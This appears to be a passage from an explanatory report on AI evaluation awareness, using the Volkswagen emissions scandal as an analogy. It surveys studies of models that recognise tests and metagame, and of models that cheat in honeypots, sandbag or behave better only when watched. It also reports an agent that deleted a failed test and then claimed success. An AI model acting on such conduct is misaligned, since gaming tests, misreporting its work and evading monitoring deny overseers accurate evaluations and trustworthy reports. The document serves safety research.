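The overall mismatch detection rate is 70 percent (28 of 40), but no family has a rate close to that. A company about to give its chatbot new tools should expect the checker to miss most of the resulting problems. Like the shift detectors described earlier, this checker raises many more alarms on harmless shifts than on ordinary data.

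Ten shifts per family are enough to reveal a weakness as large as the one with new tools, but too few to show that the checker is reliable. Even if it had caught all ten shifts in a family, it could still miss up to 26 percent of such shifts. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 10 percent, the team would need 29 independent shifts in that family with no misses. Most companies won't pay for that many in every family, so they should probably concentrate on the changes they expect soon and those that could do the most harm.

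If the tested mechanism is an AI model, the testers also have to consider whether it can recognize the test. After each round, they can publish the shifts they used and write new ones. The published shifts are no longer secret, but they still work as regression tests.

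## What happens when the tested system recognises the test?

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published exhaust measurements from three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens. On rollers in a California laboratory, the Volkswagens emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, below the US limit of 0.043. On the road, measured with portable instruments, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road, so a diesel car could evidently meet it in ordinary driving.

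In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's engine software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect official emissions tests, and ran the emissions controls fully only during those tests.

The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, but the car's emissions were different there than on the road, so the test itself caused a distribution shift. Keeping the test's details secret might not have helped much, because a car on rollers doesn't need to steer, and its software could detect the test from that whatever speeds the regulator chose.

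An undisclosed shift has the same weakness. It stops designers from preparing for a particular change, but the tested system may still notice that it is in a test. If it then behaves differently, it does so on both the ordinary and the shifted data. Comparing the two sets of results won't reveal the problem, because neither shows how the system behaves in real use.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose. An AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

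### Recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study that did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where random guessing would score 0.5. The models detected artificial web pages and familiar formatting, and some could name the benchmark. They also classified transcripts as tests too often.

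A model that can correctly say whether a prompt is a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. Researchers therefore also search its chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Beam's developers track such remarks, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that their absence isn't evidence that a model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models, and a simple classifier could use it to tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six.

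The effect of recognition on the model's behavior matters most for a safety score. To measure that effect, researchers have to add or remove signs of a test and see whether the behavior changes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model can internally represent the difference between tests and real use without acting on it. Superficial formatting can also change its behavior, even if the model has no reusable internal representation of a test.

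*Metagaming* is a broader term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters don't have. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe a model that considered breaking a rule against using code, then decided to obey because someone might inspect the record. A model can metagame without believing it is being tested, and it may be wrong about what the graders want. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in one evaluation had gone beyond reasoning about grading and tried to find out how the evaluation was scored.

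### How easily GPT-5.2 recognized tests

Williams and colleagues simulate deployment by replaying real conversations with a new model. They compared three indicators of test awareness in GPT-5.2. For the first, separate copies of GPT-5.2 read finished transcripts and classified each as a test or real use. For the other two, monitors searched the original chains of thought for metagaming and for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test.

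| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
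| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The classifier relied heavily on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it misclassified, people seem to have been trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The indicators differ most on the tests for reward hacking. The model reasoned about grading or oversight in three quarters of the transcripts, but explicit statements of awareness appeared in only about 1 percent. A developer who looked only for those statements might have concluded that awareness was rare.

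The first column matters because, in the worst case, a model would misbehave only in conversations that it wouldn't classify as tests. Suppose it did so in 100 of every 100,000 real conversations. At the rates in the table, the same misbehaviour would appear about 100 times per 100,000 conversations in a simulated deployment, but about once per 100,000 in OpenAI-Proof QA, the least recognisable of the conventional tests. Nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. The classifier also had an advantage over a model in the middle of a task, because it saw the whole transcript and was asked to judge whether it was a test.

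A model's stated awareness of alignment tests can grow during training that includes no alignment tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in an early version of OpenAI's o3 while the model was learning to solve hard tasks by trial and error. The incentives in a test also made a difference. In one test, the model learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above a threshold, and its mentions of evaluation rose sharply during training. There was no such rise when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score blocked deployment.

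### Does recognition make a model look safer?

People usually worry that a model will behave better in the test, as the Volkswagens did. As evidence of this, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test made covert harmful behavior more common, and adding awareness made it less common.

A more recent study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, in a honeypot, a test that offers an easy chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next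 most honest model, but it still exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding benchmark. The work took a few days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the main result comes from a single honeypot.

On tests of dangerous capabilities, a lower score makes a model look safer. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

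Recognition can also make a model look worse. In December 2026 OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The underlying study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), covers long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. The study compared six models' success on a test of respecting warnings with their success in similar situations from anonymized logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

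All six models did worse in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the reasoning included a mention of being in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of production cases. The production figures are surprisingly high, perhaps because a real warning can look like something a tester planted.

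Hsu and Arnesen favor the explanation that the models often misidentified the purpose of the test. A warning that appears mid-task can resemble a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads. A model that takes the test to be about resisting injections may ignore the warning to pass. Attempts succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8 percent when it guessed that the test was about resisting injections. The overall rate was 46.1 percent.

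Those correlations may not be causal, since a model might guess wrong more often on harder tasks, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but its success rose substantially when it was told the correct objective and fell substantially when it was told an incorrect one. This is good evidence that the guessed objective matters, but weaker evidence that awareness alone doesn't, because the models already suspected a test in most cases and telling them may have added little.

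The guessed objective of a test seems to affect other models' behaviour too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the open model Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of following instructions rather than a test of its boundaries.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately mistrained a version of Claude on the most exploitable automatically graded tasks it could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but, like the normal version, refused to help with a terrorist plot. When Anthropic told the model that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, it could get the model to help with such requests.

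Awareness of being tested doesn't always have a large effect on a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, and another in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

### Why a fixed correction doesn't work

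The first six models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 points lower in the test than in production, so a developer can't correct for the difference by adding the same number of points to every score. A new model that scores 50 percent in the test might succeed anywhere from about 60 to 87 percent of the time in production, even if its gap falls within the same range.

The test was still useful for comparing the six models, since OpenAI says that those with higher test scores also tended to do better in production. But it can misrank models whose scores are close. If one model scores 60 percent on the test and 70 percent in production, and another scores 50 percent and 87 percent, the test favours the wrong one. Hsu and Arnesen also describe their matching of tests to real cases as approximate, so part of each gap between test and production scores may come from differences between the tasks.

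A developer could also close the gap without anyone learning anything from it. If the model guesses the right objective in half of its attempts and the opposite one in the other half, it scores 42 percent at the success rates above. If clearer instructions raise the share of right guesses to 80 percent, the score rises to about 54 percent, though the model responds to real warnings as it did before. Even the 61.3 percent success rate isn't an estimate of real behavior, because it comes only from attempts in which the model correctly guessed what the testers wanted.

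A developer also can't assume that an earlier model's gap will apply to a newer one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated review of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. OpenAI's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

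cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint seems fair. A reader who knows only that awareness influenced 43 percent of transcripts can't tell which way to adjust the result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* proposes measuring the gap between matched contexts as

SVG = |*S*₁ − *S*₂|,

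where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are a model's safety scores in a context that looks like a test and one that doesn't. This gives the size of the effect, but the absolute value removes its sign. A model that is 20 points safer in tests and one that is 20 points less safe get the same number, although only the first is likely to produce false greens.

### Making tests harder to recognize

The most direct remedy is to make the test resemble real use. Replaying real conversations comes close for ordinary chats, as the table shows. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, and GPT-6 Astra showed signs of awareness of being tested in simulated coding tasks. Even when the task is real, a system can still recognise the test if a simulated tool returns something inconsistent.

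Better simulated tools help. Williams and colleagues' simulator can use the original session to return an identical result for an identical command. This also preserves real failures, such as a brief outage, which matters because unexpected failures often set off misbehavior. But the original session is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a good forecast.

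Adding realistic detail to a test can also be wasted effort. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness. That change is easy to make, but if the real product includes such instructions, it makes the test less like real use.

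Another option is to suppress awareness directly, by altering the model's internal activity or by training it not to think about tests. But training may teach the model to hide the thought. In one test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent before alignment training to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to state its reasoning about the graders.

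Testers can also leave the system's awareness of the test alone and check whether it affects behaviour, by running the same task with and without a clear sign of a test, as peralice did. This method is simple, and a large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is ambiguous. Fable 5.1 may have cheated about as often in both versions because being in a test didn't affect its behaviour, or because it had recognised the honeypot even without the sign.

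A test can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise it. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security systems in a test and believes the job is real. The model may still behave differently if the company uses it for another kind of security work.

### Checking live behavior

The researchers in West Virginia exposed the problem with Volkswagen's cars by measuring them on the road. The equivalent for AI is to examine real sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from internal use at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in about 2 percent of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the tests were converted.

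This kind of check needs no assumption about how models behave in tests, but it comes after people have started using the model, and a sample of 8,600 sessions will miss most rare failures. It also covers only recorded sessions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model working with sensitive data may conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions. If it behaves well only where it expects monitoring, its behaviour will be better in the recorded sessions than in the rest.
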